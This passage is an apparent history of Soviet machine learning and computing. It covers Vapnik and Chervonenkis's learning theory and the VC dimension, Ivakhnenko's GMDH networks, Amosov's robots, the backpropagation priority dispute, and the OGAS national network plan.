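Suppose the user accepts an error rate of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of doing worse, so κ = 0.1 and η = 0.05. For a single rule fixed in advance, ln N is 0 and −ln η is about 3.0, so 30 examples are enough. If the machine chooses among a million rules, ln N is about 13.8 and it needs 169 examples. With a trillion rules it needs 307. Choosing among more rules therefore takes more examples, but the number grows slowly. Western computer scientists reinvented this formulation in the 1980s and named it "probably approximately correct" learning.

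### The quarrel over N

Many of their colleagues were annoyed that the formula included N. They usually argued that if 30 examples are enough to test any given rule, they must also be enough to test the one the machine picks. Yakov Khurgin, a mathematician and friend of Lerner, had calculated with a student that about 300 observations would bring any learning machine within 10 per cent of the best result, without any restrictions.

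The mistake is easy to see with worthless rules. If a million rules guess "yes" or "no" at random on 20 examples, each has about one chance in a million of getting all 20 right, so there is a better than even chance that at least one will. A machine that picks this rule has learned nothing, despite the rule's perfect record. In an argument in summer 1965, Chervonenkis compared the search for the best rule to a visit to a venereal clinic. Few people in Moscow had syphilis, but the proportion was far higher among people at the clinic.

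Khurgin objected that Vapnik and Chervonenkis were "demanding uniform convergence", meaning that training error rates should come close to the true error rates for all rules at once. Chervonenkis replied that they were. The phrase later appeared in the titles of their best-known papers.

Their critics were right that the theory was limited. It worked only for a finite list of rules, and a perceptron whose inputs can take any value has infinitely many possible boundaries. For inputs that are only on or off, Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that there are at most 2^(n²) boundaries for n inputs. With 100 inputs and the same κ and η as before, the formula gives about 69,000 examples. Tsypkin refused to discuss such results. "Spare me your talk of some finite set of decision rules", he told them, because he considered the continuous case settled long ago.

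Aizerman's group also had a result that did not require a finite list. The American mathematician Albert Novikoff had proved that a perceptron makes at most D²/ρ² mistakes in training, where D is the greatest distance between any two examples and ρ is the width of the gap between the classes. The group used this bound to calculate how many examples were enough, regardless of the number of inputs. But the gap could be tiny, which would make the bound very large. Chervonenkis realized that any useful guarantee had to limit either the number of inputs or the ratio D²/ρ².

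At a national conference on a ship in the Black Sea in September 1965, many speakers presented algorithms that always converged without any restrictions. Kovalevskii, a professor from Kyiv who was building a machine that could read, asked Vapnik and Chervonenkis why they did not stop the speakers, but the two had nothing better to offer yet.

### From finite lists to the VC dimension

The breakthrough came in summer 1966. In June, Chervonenkis noticed something simple about the generalized portrait. Take l + 1 random examples, compute the portrait, then remove one example and compute it again. If that example was not a marginal vector, the portrait stays the same and still classifies it correctly. The number of marginal vectors that matter is at most n, the number of inputs, and every example is equally likely to be the one removed. The average probability of error after l examples is therefore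 at most

n / (l + 1)

With 100 inputs, 999 examples bring the average error to 10 per cent or less. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier kind because it concerns an average over many training sets, and it requires that a flat boundary can separate the classes. But it needs far fewer than 69,000 examples, and the inputs can take any value. Vapnik was embarrassed that they had missed something so easy, and the result did not appear in print until 1974.

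It suggested a more general approach. A user can test a machine on a second batch of l examples, so only 2l points matter. However many rules there are, they can label 2l points in only a finite number of ways, and this number can replace N. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called the largest number of ways a set of rules can label l points the set's growth function.

For straight lines that divide points in a plane, the growth function follows from a formula that the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli's work made possible in the 1850s:

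| Points | Labellings that a straight line can produce | All possible labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 92 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 9,902 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because lines can label some sets of three points in every possible way but no set of four. Beyond the VC dimension, the growth function falls further and further below the total number of possible labelings. Its logarithm rises so slowly that with enough examples the guarantee becomes as good as the user likes.

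Vapnik and Chervonenkis began to suspect that there were only two cases. Either the rules can produce every labelling of some set of points of any given size, or the growth function rises no faster than a power of l. Vapnik thought this would be very hard to prove even if it was true. Chervonenkis brought him a proof two months later. In the first case, no number of examples can guarantee success for every source of data. A machine that can memorize any list of answers falls into this case, so its perfect record in training is no evidence of how it will do on new examples.

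In their 1974 book *Theory of Pattern Recognition*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis used a measure they called "capacity" to choose between simple and complicated rules. American researchers named it the "VC dimension" in the 1980s. The book's method, structural risk minimization, arranges the rules in nested sets of increasing capacity and finds the rule with the lowest training error in each set. It then selects the one with the lowest guaranteed error, which combines the rule's training error with a penalty for the capacity of its set.

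### Getting the results into print

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis announced the theory in a three-page note for *Doklady*, the proceedings of the Academy of Sciences, which printed only papers presented by a member of the Academy. They wanted Andrey Kolmogorov to present theirs, and in 1966 they sent it directly to the journal. The journal passed it to Kolmogorov, who gave it to the probability theorist Boris Gnedenko to read. Vapnik and Chervonenkis then heard nothing for a long time.

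When they finally traced the note to Gnedenko, he told them that it was not statistics. According to Gammerman and Vovk, he explained that statistics was what he, Kolmogorov and their students did, and that none of his own people would ever work in this new area. Trapeznikov, who was also a member of the Academy, then presented the note himself. They changed two lines, one of them the name of the presenter, and the journal moved the note from "Probability theory" to "Cybernetics" and published it in 1968.

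This account comes from the researchers Gnedenko turned away, since Gammerman and Vovk name both Chervonenkis and Vapnik among their informants. The date of the second submission is also uncertain. Gammerman and Vovk's article gives 6 October 1967, but the bibliography they published alongside it gives 6 October 1966. The later date fits the long silence better. Chervonenkis also remembered working on the final version into 1967, so he and Vapnik may have changed more than two lines.

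An English translation came out the same year. Bottou's *In hindsight* describes the note as the true beginning of statistical learning theory. He observes that its opening paragraphs already justify the mathematics by the needs of learning algorithms. This seems anachronistic for 1968, but it reflected the popularity of learning machines at the institute.

The full paper with proofs was harder to publish. Vapnik and Chervonenkis wrote it in 1966 and submitted it to a probability journal in May 1969, but it appeared only in 1971. In 1969 the American mathematician Richard Dudley reviewed their short note for *Mathematical Reviews* and called its results "very interesting". According to Vapnik, whose account reached Gammerman and Vovk through Bottou, this review was instrumental in getting permission to publish the full paper. The only evidence for this is Vapnik's memory, but the dates are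 consistent with it.

The central result probably also spread abroad through Dudley's reviews. In 1972 the mathematician Norbert Sauer proved a sharper version, the lemma that now bears his name, after Paul Erdős had passed the question on to him. Sauer credited nobody with the conjecture in his paper, and he later told Bottou that he did not remember what context Erdős said it had come up in.

The delays came from a leading probabilist, not from Marxism. He judged the work by the boundaries of his own discipline, as a referee in any country might have done. The Soviet system differed in offering few ways around his judgment, because the authors needed an academician's signature for one paper and official permission for the other. They got the signature because their director had the rank to sign and was willing to do so.

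### Cancer, weather and gold

From the mid-1960s the institute applied the generalized portrait to real problems. Its largest medical project was with the All-Union Cancer Center, where the methods helped doctors diagnose patients and identify high-risk groups, according to *Alexey Ya. Chervonenkis*, the Institute of Control Sciences' page on his career. The bibliography of *On the Work of the Institute of Control Sciences*, a survey of the institute's pattern recognition research, shows the range of applications. In 1971 Tamara Glazkova and colleagues wrote about using a computer to distinguish cancer of the oesophagus from harmless damage on X-rays. Vapnik worked with meteorologists in 1974 on predicting dangerous weather, and with Glazkova and another colleague in 1980 on ranking cancer drugs for clinical tests. Others at the institute used automatic classification to sort minerals and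 to predict how long klystrons, powerful tubes used in radar sets, would last.

The system with the best record of regular use was at Murun-Tau in Uzbekistan, the world's largest open-pit gold mine. The miners drilled holes ten metres deep in a grid, five metres apart, and measured the gold in a sample from each hole. Each hole represented a block of rock five metres square and ten metres deep. If the sample was rich enough, they processed the block. Otherwise, they threw it away.

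A narrow hole is a poor guide to a whole block, and the measurements were inaccurate. Suppose a block is worth processing at two grams of gold per tonne or more, and its hole shows 2.5 grams while all the holes around it show about one. The old method would send the block to the mill, although the high reading was probably an accident. Chervonenkis and geologists from another Academy institute used the neighbouring holes as well. The hardest part was estimating how strongly the amounts of gold at two points depend on each other at different distances and in different directions.

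Chervonenkis started working with the geologists in 1968, and the system went into operation 18 years later, in 1986. He and his colleagues received the State Prize for it in 1987, and the mine was still using it in 2015. Of all the institute's applications, this one comes closest to a lasting capability, because it produced a working system that its user relied on.

### What the institute lacked

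Computers were the most obvious shortage. The institute developed its first learning method by setting resistors, and although digital machines arrived in 1964, a proper library of programs for the generalized portrait came out only in 1973. Soviet civilian researchers generally had too few computers. The shortage did little harm to the theory and may even have helped it, since it gave Vapnik and Chervonenkis a reason to think about scalar products. But the theory dealt with how many examples a machine needs, so it was most useful to people who had plenty of data and the computers to process it.

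The rival laboratories also never combined their best ideas. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the generalized portrait, a method that used only scalar products, and Aizerman's group had kernels, which can replace scalar products. Putting a kernel into the generalized portrait gives the support vector machine, which researchers at Bell Labs in the United States invented in the early 1990s, after Vapnik had moved there. Guyon, who took part in that work, had been comparing kernel methods with neural networks since 1989 (Guyon, 2016, *Data Mining History*).

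The lack of much practical use for the combination at the time explains the missed opportunity better than Trapeznikov's policy of rivalry does, though rivalry may have made cooperation less attractive. The laboratories were not isolated from each other. The June 1964 issue of the institute's journal carried the potential functions paper and a paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis on consecutive pages, and Chervonenkis knew the other group's theorems well enough to compare them with his own. American researchers could read both papers in English, and they did not combine the two ideas for more than 25 years either.

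Some of the founders also moved on. Braverman turned to mathematical economics from 1968 and died in 1977. Lerner asked to emigrate in 1971, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis went to another laboratory at the institute. Vapnik received his higher doctorate only in 1984, after a failed first attempt. The councils that directed official AI research did not include the group. The institute survived and reported nearly 1,000 staff in a booklet from after 1998.

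The most serious problem was a lack of industrial users. The partners in the main projects were other research institutes, such as the Cancer Center and the geologists' institute, which brought the methods to mines and hospitals. No computer manufacturer or software producer depended on the theory, so nobody outside research had a reason to pay for the next version. Bongard's laboratory, at a different Moscow institute, had one of the clearest industrial successes with Kora, a pattern recognition program that helped to find oil. In 1971, at the last rest stop before he died in a climbing accident, Bongard told his companions that this success had gained the laboratory permission to work on pure science.

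## Multilayer networks in Kyiv and later Soviet neural network work

Alexey Ivakhnenko worked in Kyiv at the Institute of Cybernetics of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, where Viktor Glushkov was also planning a national computer network. While Vapnik and Chervonenkis in Moscow were working out how many examples a machine needs to learn from, Ivakhnenko wanted to make predictions from as few as a dozen. One of his early problems was predicting fish populations in rivers, according to *Polynomial Neural Networks*, an introduction to his method.

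In *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, Ivakhnenko (1971) argued that standard control theory was inadequate for systems such as the fish in a river or a national economy. Engineers must know how the parts of a system affect each other before they can write differential equations for it, and nobody knows this for such systems. He proposed to generate many formulas without assuming this knowledge, then use data to select among them. He compared this to plant breeding, in which a breeder sows many seeds, crosses the best plants and sows again. It takes several generations to produce a good plant, but after too many the stock degenerates.

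### How the method works

Ivakhnenko's Group Method of Data Handling (GMDH) builds a network one layer at a time. Suppose an engineer has 40 yearly records of a river. Each contains ten measurements, such as temperature and flow, along with the size of the fish population a year later. The engineer sets 20 records aside for checking and uses the other 20 for training.

1. Form every pair of measurements. Ten measurements give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
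2. For each pair, u and v, fit the formula y = a + bu + cv + duv + eu² + fv² to the training records. The best six coefficients are the ones that give the smallest average squared error, and finding them only means solving six linear equations.
3. Calculate the error of each formula on the checking records. Keep the ten formulas with the smallest errors and discard the other 35.
4. Treat the outputs of these ten formulas as ten new measurements, form their 45 pairs, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
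5. Stop when the smallest checking error no longer falls, and use the best formula from any layer.

If the smallest errors in five successive layers are 12, 8, 6, 5 and 5.5 per cent, the engineer stops and takes the best formula from the fourth layer. The engineer measures these errors on the checking records, where a rise means that the network has begun to fit chance patterns in the data. Errors on the training records cannot be used to decide when to stop, because a new layer can always match the previous one there by copying its best formula.

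Each fitted formula is one unit of the network. A single unit can solve the two-switch problem that a perceptron cannot, because u + v − 2uv equals 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. Further layers allow more complicated formulas. The first layer produces polynomials of degree two, and each new layer can square the outputs of the last, so the highest possible degree doubles with each layer and reaches 2⁸ = 256 with eight layers.

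A complete polynomial of degree 256 in ten inputs has about 4 × 10¹⁷ coefficients, too many for anyone to fit directly. In the eight-layer GMDH network, at most 55 units contribute to the final answer: one in the last layer, then two, four, and eight in the layers before it, and ten in each of the first four. Together they have at most 330 coefficients, and the engineer never fits more than six at once. However, the network can represent only a tiny share of all polynomials of degree 256.

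### A model of the British economy

Ivakhnenko demonstrated the method on the British economy. He had figures for seven variables from 1954 to 1968, and one of his targets was an index based on income from employment and gross trading surplus. He removed the long-term trend from each variable and picked the 14 inputs that correlated most strongly with the target, including values from earlier years. This left him with 13 data points, ten for training and three for checking. Each layer had 91 possible pairs of inputs, and he kept the best 14.

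The checking error first reached a minimum in the sixth layer, at 2.71 per cent, where the polynomial had degree 64. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014), a history of the field, describes the 1971 network as having eight layers. Both figures may be right, since the model Ivakhnenko used had six layers, but he had to compute at least one more to see that the error had stopped falling.

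Its error, which Ivakhnenko called "extremely low", is less impressive than it looks. He stressed that he had measured it on separate data, but he had also used those same three points to choose among 91 candidates in every layer, 546 in all. With so many candidates, some will fit by luck, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis had been telling their colleagues in Moscow.

The forecast for 1969 is a better test. The trend alone gave 0.6857, the network raised this by 1.77 per cent to 0.6978, and the true value was 0.691. The network correctly put the index above its trend, but it overshot so far that the trend alone was closer. Ivakhnenko noted that he could get this forecast only by calculating the coefficients to at least 15 decimal places, which suggests that the formula was fragile. One year proves little, and this result is thin support for his prediction that the theory would bring "a complete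 revolution" in forecasting and pattern recognition.

He also expected political benefits. He argued that scientists would no longer have to wait half a century to learn which economic system was better, because they could fit polynomials to both and immediately prove the potential advantages of socialism. He made this argument in an American engineering journal, citing Lenin in support.

Schmidhuber calls GMDH networks, which learned through several layers, perhaps the first deep learning systems of their type. He dates them to a 1965 publication by Ivakhnenko and Lapa, three years before the usual date of 1968.

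### How it differs from gradient descent

Tsypkin's general scheme corrected a machine's weights by gradient descent, which requires knowing how the error changes with each weight. Engineers usually use backpropagation to calculate this for all the weights of a multilayer network at once. The computer runs an example forwards through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards to calculate how each weight affected it.

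The smallest case has one inner unit and one output unit, each of which multiplies its input by a weight. If the inner weight is 2, the output weight is 3 and the input is 1, the inner unit produces 2 and the network outputs 6. If the right answer is 5, the output is too high by 1.

- For the output weight, the slope is this error times the inner unit's value: 1 × 2 = 2.
- For the inner weight, the error first passes back through the output weight, and the result is multiplied by the input: 1 × 3 × 1 = 3.

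Subtracting 0.05 times each slope changes the inner weight to 1.85 and the output weight to 2.9, and the output falls to about 5.4. One backward pass gives the slopes for every weight in a network of any size. Changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network would give nearly the same slopes, but a network with 1,000 weights would need 1,000 extra runs.

GMDH trains a network one layer at a time, fitting each unit to the final answer and then freezing it, with no backward pass. This can fail when the inputs are informative only in larger groups. Suppose there are four switches and the answer is "yes" when an odd number of them are on. Each first-layer unit takes two inputs, and the states of any two switches give no information about the answer, so GMDH has no basis for choosing among the units. Backpropagation can train inner units to compute something that later layers can use, even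 if it doesn't predict the answer by itself.

In return, GMDH needs no starting weights or step size, sets the number of layers automatically, and finds the best coefficients for each unit in a single calculation. This suited the Soviet Union, where computer time was scarce. Ivakhnenko's co-author Koppa published a GMDH program for the BESM-6, a large Soviet computer, in 1971.

### Who took up GMDH

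American engineers heard of GMDH almost at once. Roger Barron of Adaptronics, a Virginia company, met Ivakhnenko in the Soviet Union in 1968 and invited him to write the 1971 paper, which Barron's colleague Anthony Mucciardi edited. The Kyiv journal *Avtomatika*, where Ivakhnenko published regularly, also appeared in English translation. Schmidhuber lists applications of GMDH by other researchers from 1976 to 2008.

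Ivakhnenko also had successors trained in the method. By the Kyiv group's count, scientists in several countries defended more than 220 candidate dissertations (roughly equivalent to PhDs) and 27 higher doctorates on GMDH. Gorodnichy, who took a doctorate at the institute in 1997, worked there with Ivakhnenko and his son Grigory, who had joined his father's research.

GMDH left the most durable results of the Soviet work on multilayer networks. It had a school and a foreign following, and it ran on ordinary computers, so no factory had to build special hardware for it. That may be why it lasted. A ministry or factory that ran its planning on GMDH for years would be much stronger evidence of lasting capability than dissertations and articles, though the British example shows why a planner might have hesitated to use it.

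### Amosov's robots

Another group in Kyiv built wheeled robots controlled by neural networks. Its head, Nikolai Amosov, was a well-known heart surgeon who ran both a clinic and a department of biocybernetics, which shared a site for years. In 1965 he published *Modeling of Thinking and of the Mind*, which treated the mind as a system for processing information. *The "Bible" of the Biocybernetics Department*, a history of the group, describes a mildly hostile reception but no official interference. It suggests that Amosov's seat in the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, helped make his ideas acceptable.

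Amosov at first objected strongly to building hardware. Ernst Kussul, a researcher in the department who later succeeded him as its head, persuaded him and led the work. The result was a series of vehicles:

| Vehicle | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TAIR | 1972–1975 | Reach a given point while avoiding obstacles |
| MALYSH | 1979 | Find out how a robot's network could learn |
| STAR | 1980–1981 | Test control methods for a large robot built on a commercial truck loader |
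| MAVR | 1984–1986 | Cross rough, uneven ground |

TAIR was a three-wheeled powered cart with a rangefinder and touch sensors. Its network was built in hardware, with transistor circuits as the units and resistors as the connections. The researchers tested it in the park beside the clinic, where it had to steer around people, trees and benches. The department concluded from these trials that a robot in natural surroundings needed a network that could learn. The researchers showed a film of TAIR at an international AI conference in Tbilisi in 1975. According to the history, it was the first autonomous transport robot in the Soviet Union.

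The Ministry of Defence ordered MAVR, a robot that ran its neural network on an onboard computer and had its control circuits inside barrel-shaped wheels for protection. If institutions were the main obstacle, having the most powerful customer in the country should have helped. The robot programme still ended with MAVR, leaving prototypes and a book, *Neurocomputers and Intelligent Robots*.

This counts only weakly against the institutional explanation, because no country had a vehicle of this kind in regular service in the 1980s. According to the department's history, industry was to blame because it could not make effective use of the intelligent devices that scientists offered. Researchers naturally prefer that explanation to the possibility that their robots did not work well enough. But it fits the wider pattern. In the 1980s the party and government issued direct instructions to develop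 robotics, so neither ideology nor official neglect can explain why the boom faded.

The department moved on to VESTA, a program that helped experts represent their own knowledge as a network, and its members continued to work on neural networks after 1991.

### Did Soviet researchers invent backpropagation?

Alexander Galushkin's book *Synthesis of Multilayer Pattern Recognition Systems* came out in Moscow in 1974. *On the Priority of Soviet Science in Neuroinformatics* (Yasnitsky, 2019), a tribute to Galushkin, credits him and his colleagues with solving the problem of training multilayer networks in 1972. The American Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his Harvard thesis two years later. *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for the algorithm to be officially renamed "Galushkin's Method".

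The dates look less favourable to this claim once the work of other countries is included. The entries for Western work follow Schmidhuber.

| Year | Researchers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1962 | Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus (United States) | Passed slopes backwards through control systems with many stages |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa (Finland) | Described the efficient backward calculation for any network of operations, with computer code but without mentioning neural networks |
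| 1972–1973 | Galushkin and colleagues (Soviet Union) | Published papers on training multilayer pattern recognition systems |
| 1974 | Galushkin | Published his book on the subject |
| 1974 | Werbos (United States) | Gave a preliminary discussion of the method for neural networks |
| 1981 | Werbos | Applied the efficient method specifically to neural networks |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (United States) | Showed in experiments that inner units learn useful features, and made the method popular |

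The titles of the 1972 and 1973 papers show that Galushkin's group was working on multilayer training before Werbos finished his thesis. In *The Need to Protect Scientific Priority*, Yasnitsky (2023) dates the start of this work to 1970. The earlier date is less convincing because the 1970 paper's title refers to criteria for adaptive recognition systems and does not mention layers.

Backpropagation is an efficient way of computing the gradient, the full set of slopes, so whether the group had it depends on how it calculated them. Yasnitsky relies on a comparison by Eduard Aved'yan, who worked at the Institute of Control Sciences and published *Learning algorithms for multilayer neural networks* (1995). Aved'yan found that the Soviet and American algorithms gave equally good results and differed mainly in how they computed the gradient. Yasnitsky presents this as support for Soviet priority,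 but if the Soviet method computed the gradient differently, Galushkin had found another way to train the same networks.

The LessWrong post, by contrast, says that Galushkin started from the error at the output and distributed it back across the inner units, which would amount to backpropagation. The book went to press on 28 February 1974, six months before Werbos's thesis in August, and the post takes this as proof that the discoveries were not independent. But the post says elsewhere that Werbos worked independently, and a Russian book could hardly have influenced a Harvard thesis so quickly.

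Even on the reading most generous to Galushkin's group, Linnainmaa published the general calculation first. The group still deserves credit for being among the first to train several layers by gradient methods, probably without knowing of the work in Finland or the United States.

The book had a print run of 8,000 copies and appeared only in Russian, which helps to explain why foreigners overlooked it. Russian accounts also credit Bartsev and Okhonin, in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, with working out backpropagation independently in 1986. If they did, the method was still not common knowledge in the Soviet Union 12 years after Galushkin's book, even though the book should have been easier to find there than abroad.

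The Soviet Union probably did not miss an early chance at modern deep learning. According to Schmidhuber, researchers had found by the late 1980s that backpropagation worked well only in networks with few layers. Rumelhart and his colleagues succeeded through experiments, which depended more on having computers than on having the idea first.

### Neurocomputers

Soviet researchers used the word "neurocomputer" loosely. *SNC*, a later paper by Misuno, Rachkovskij and colleagues from the Glushkov centre in Kyiv, distinguishes several levels of neurocomputer. The lowest is a description of a network and its algorithms, and the next is a program running on an ordinary computer. A report that an institute had a neurocomputer therefore does not prove that anyone had built a new machine.

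Yasnitsky wrote in 2019 that by the early 1980s the world had learned of Soviet neurocomputers that could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, guide missiles and keep working after serious damage. In 2023 he dated the friend-or-foe machines to the late 1980s and placed them at Snezhinsk, a closed city where nuclear weapons were designed. Neither account includes a technical description or names a customer. Secrecy could explain these omissions, but it would also have kept the machines from civilian researchers, so they could have done little for the country's wider capability.

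The civilian record is more modest. According to Yasnitsky, Galushkin led the development and introduction of several systems for recognizing medical data and signals between 1971 and 1978, and designed several neurocomputers. *Neuromathematic* (Galushkin, Sudarikov and Shabanov, 1991), submitted in June 1991, six months before the Soviet Union dissolved, was still setting out basic principles for choosing a network's structure and constructing algorithms for neurocomputers.

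Western observers had expected more of Soviet neural network research. The CIA found in 1964 that the party and government were giving substantial support to AI theory. In a later assessment, it judged that Soviet pattern recognition had reached a "relatively high plane of accomplishment" in 1965, and mentioned hardware models of single neurons and of networks. Interest in neural networks then fell in the United States, partly because of a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of the perceptron, giving the Soviet Union a chance to move ahead.

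Dunin-Barkowski, Marks and Snyder (1992) wrote in the *Preface* to the proceedings of a symposium in Rostov-on-Don that Soviet research had flourished while the field was in recession in the West. They were inviting foreigners to see Russian work, so they had reason to praise it, but the robots and the GMDH literature show that the activity was real. Much of it was also closer to natural science than to engineering. The publisher's description of a volume of Soviet conference papers, on the Blackwell's website, stresses the research's ties with the electrical study of nerve cells and with statistical physics. Such work could flourish for years without producing a computer that people wanted to use outside the laboratory.

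The same preface dates the new era in the field to a conference in San Diego in 1987. That summer the US defence research agency DARPA asked a group of advisers to plan an initiative in neural networks. The resulting study ran from October to February and was published as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). Soviet researchers also organized quickly. A 1988 conference on neurocomputer architecture in Pushchino, a science town south of Moscow, led to the Russian Neural Networks Society, and the international workshop *Neurocomputers and Attention* (1989) met in Moscow. Soviet researchers had kept a community and ideas during the American slump, but the revival they joined had begun in the United States.

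### The field around 1991

The society's members came from several Soviet republics and included Ivakhnenko, Kussul and Vapnik. Most of them had been unable to travel abroad for political reasons, and by 1992 they could not afford to. Witali Dunin-Barkowski and his colleagues gave this as a reason for bringing Western researchers to a symposium in Rostov. Dunin-Barkowski was in North Carolina planning the symposium in August 1991 when the attempted coup in Moscow began and collapsed.

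Western engineers were curious about Soviet neural network research. The American engineer Donald Wunsch presented a survey, *Neural Networks in the Former Soviet Union*, at an aerospace computing conference in 1993, and another with the same title at the World Congress on Neural Networks in 1994. This interest led to Wunsch's lasting collaboration with Kussul and Tetyana Baidyk. They wrote books together, including one in 2010 on neural networks in micromechanics.

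Other members scattered. Gorodnichy's list places Danil Prokhorov at a Toyota technical centre in the United States, Roman Borisyuk at both the University of Plymouth and Pushchino, and Vitalii Kryukov at a Moscow monastery. But many stayed. In Krasnoyarsk, Gorban' was still asking in *Neuroinformatics* what great problem the field existed to solve. A Kyiv group led by Reznik developed a neurocomputer called NEUROLAND, which appears among the publications of IMMSP NASU, an institute of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences. Russia's national neuroinformatics conference held its seventeenth meeting in 2015, and the title page of its lectures, *Лекции по нейроинформатике* (2015), lists the state nuclear corporation Rosatom among the bodies behind the conference.

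## The failed plan for a national computer network

While Ivakhnenko was building his first multilayer networks in Kyiv, the director of his institute, Viktor Glushkov, was trying to connect the whole Soviet economy by computer. His project, the largest of several such proposals, became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "statewide automated system". Moscow's planners still worked mostly from paper reports. In *The Uneasy History of the Soviet Internet*, a review of Peters's book, the historian Loren Graham describes the hope that computers under central control would handle an economy too complex for officials alone, and so make the planned economy work.

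In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev abolished the central industrial ministries and handed their factories to regional economic councils, which disrupted supplies between factories in different regions. In *The Project for a Statewide Automated Management System*, a dissertation that draws on declassified government files, Kuteinikov (2011) traces the idea of a national network to this reform. Under the plan, a computer centre in each region would help to coordinate the councils. The technical model came from the armed forces, which already used computers to control air and missile defences.

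### Kitov's two letters

Anatoly Kitov, the army engineer who had helped to rehabilitate cybernetics, made the first proposal. By 1959 he ran the military's Computation Centre No. 1, and that January he wrote to Khrushchev urging the state to use computers in economic planning. Khrushchev probably never read the letter, according to *A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024), but it reached Leonid Brezhnev, who set up a commission. In November the government resolved to produce more computers for the economy.

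Kitov had meanwhile sent a second and bolder letter, nicknamed the "Red Book". Military computer centres would have little to do in peacetime, so he proposed housing them in sites protected from attack, connecting them in one network, and letting civilian planners use the spare capacity. If war came, the whole network would switch to military work. Gerovitch reports in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the armed forces did not want to mix military and civilian work on their machines.

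The letter also criticised the armed forces' control of computing. The Ministry of Defence intercepted it and opened proceedings against Kitov. Mamali (2017), reviewing Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, calls these proceedings a show trial. Kitov lost his party membership, his post at the computer centre and his army career.

The party did not forbid the idea. In 1960 its theoretical journal, *Kommunist*, published an article by Berg, Kitov and Lyapunov on electronics in economic management, and Kitov published more on the subject in 1961. Kitov's offence seems to have been criticising his ministry over the heads of its generals and offering its machines to civilians. *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2024) mentions that he later became chief designer of a management system for a single ministry, the Ministry of Radio Industry.

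In 1962 the communications engineer Alexander Kharkevich proposed in *Kommunist* a single national system of lines to carry telephone calls, telegrams and computer data, much as one power grid supplies every kind of customer. He argued that the amount of information a country has to handle grows with the square of its industrial output, so a country that tripled its output would have nine times as much information to handle. This rule of thumb was plausible because the number of possible pairs of trading factories also grows roughly with the square of the number of factories. Kharkevich died in 1965, before any such system existed.

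### Glushkov's design

Glushkov wanted to change the economy as well as its communications. He proposed replacing paper money with electronic receipts and having the state keep a file on every worker, according to Mamali. Officials praised parts of his first version but refused to support it because of the cost. In 1963 the party and government ordered a new effort to bring computers into management, and a group of scientists under Glushkov drew up a full design.

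The 1964 design had three levels. Factories and offices would send their figures over existing telephone lines to a computer centre in a large industrial city, which would process them and pass the results to a main centre in Moscow. The Moscow centre would run the network and serve the government directly. If a tractor factory ran short of steel, news of the shortage might take weeks to reach Moscow in a routine paper report. With the network, the factory could report it the same day, the city centre could look for spare steel nearby, and Moscow would need to change the plan only if there was none.

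The scientists wanted a new state committee to run all the centres, and agencies to have separate systems only in exceptional cases. They expected automation to release up to a million people from accounting, planning and supply offices for work in production. The officials who had to approve the design therefore stood to lose staff and control over their own figures. Kuteinikov observes that the scientists completely ignored the interests of individual agencies.

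### From the scientists to the statisticians

In July 1965 the leaders of the Council of Ministers rejected the design and sent it to the Central Statistical Administration and other agencies for revision. The records of the discussion remain closed, so nobody can be sure of the leaders' reasons. That autumn the government began its general economic reform, which abolished the regional councils and restored the ministries. The scientists had organised the network by region, but it now had to serve several dozen ministries, each with factories all over the country.

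The Central Statistical Administration collected the country's economic figures and processed them by machine at its own stations. A declassified CIA study of factory computing found that most enterprises without their own management systems still got limited computing services from its regional offices and other sources. The Administration proposed to build the network out of its stations, while Gosplan, the planning agency, wanted to put computers into every ministry. Neither plan would have automated management as Glushkov intended, and officials dropped the word "unified" from the network's name.

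### The Politburo decision of 1970

Soviet leaders returned to the subject in 1969, partly because the United States was about to start ARPANET, a network connecting computers at universities, government agencies and defence sites. A commission under Vladimir Kirillin, the head of GKNT, prepared new proposals, and Glushkov defended his project before the Politburo in 1970. Peters, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016), dates the meeting to 1 October. Bodrova and Kalinov, who used party files, date the decision to 30 September.

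Brezhnev, by then the party leader, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had both informally supported Glushkov, but neither attended the meeting. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, led the opposition. He told those present about a poultry farm where a machine had raised egg production by switching the lights on and off and playing music when a hen laid an egg. Garbuzov wanted computers to do small technical jobs like this in unconnected local centres.

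In Peters's account, the Ministry of Finance and the Central Statistical Administration were competing for control of the project. The statisticians had been revising it since 1965, and controlling the network would have given them a much closer view of the economy than the finance ministry had. Santos Junior mentions an unconfirmed suspicion that Garbuzov had threatened reprisals if OGAS went ahead, which might explain the two absences. Glushkov's memoirs name both agencies, along with Gosplan, as his main opponents, so the rivals could at least agree that the scientists should not run the network.

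The Politburo approved a main directorate for computing inside GKNT and a research institute for problems of organisation and management. A decree of 8 October made the decision official. Glushkov could go on designing OGAS, but he did not get the independent state committee that was supposed to run it. The new directorate was part of GKNT, which often had to ask ministries for consent.

Santos Junior describes this as a rejection, but Kuteinikov's files show that the project continued for another ten years. The scientists signed a full design in December 1980, and the government approved it. They had got that far by letting the agencies keep their own centres, which made the system far more expensive.

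| | 1964 design | 1980 design |
|---|---|---|
| Local level | About 20,000 terminals or small centres | 22,500 centres for individual users |
| Middle level | 100 or 200 city centres, depending on the source | 2,500 centres for groups of users and 200 shared centres |
| Purpose | Manage the economy through one system | Supply existing agencies with information and computing |
| Estimated cost | 5 billion rubles | 40 billion rubles |

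### A system for every ministry

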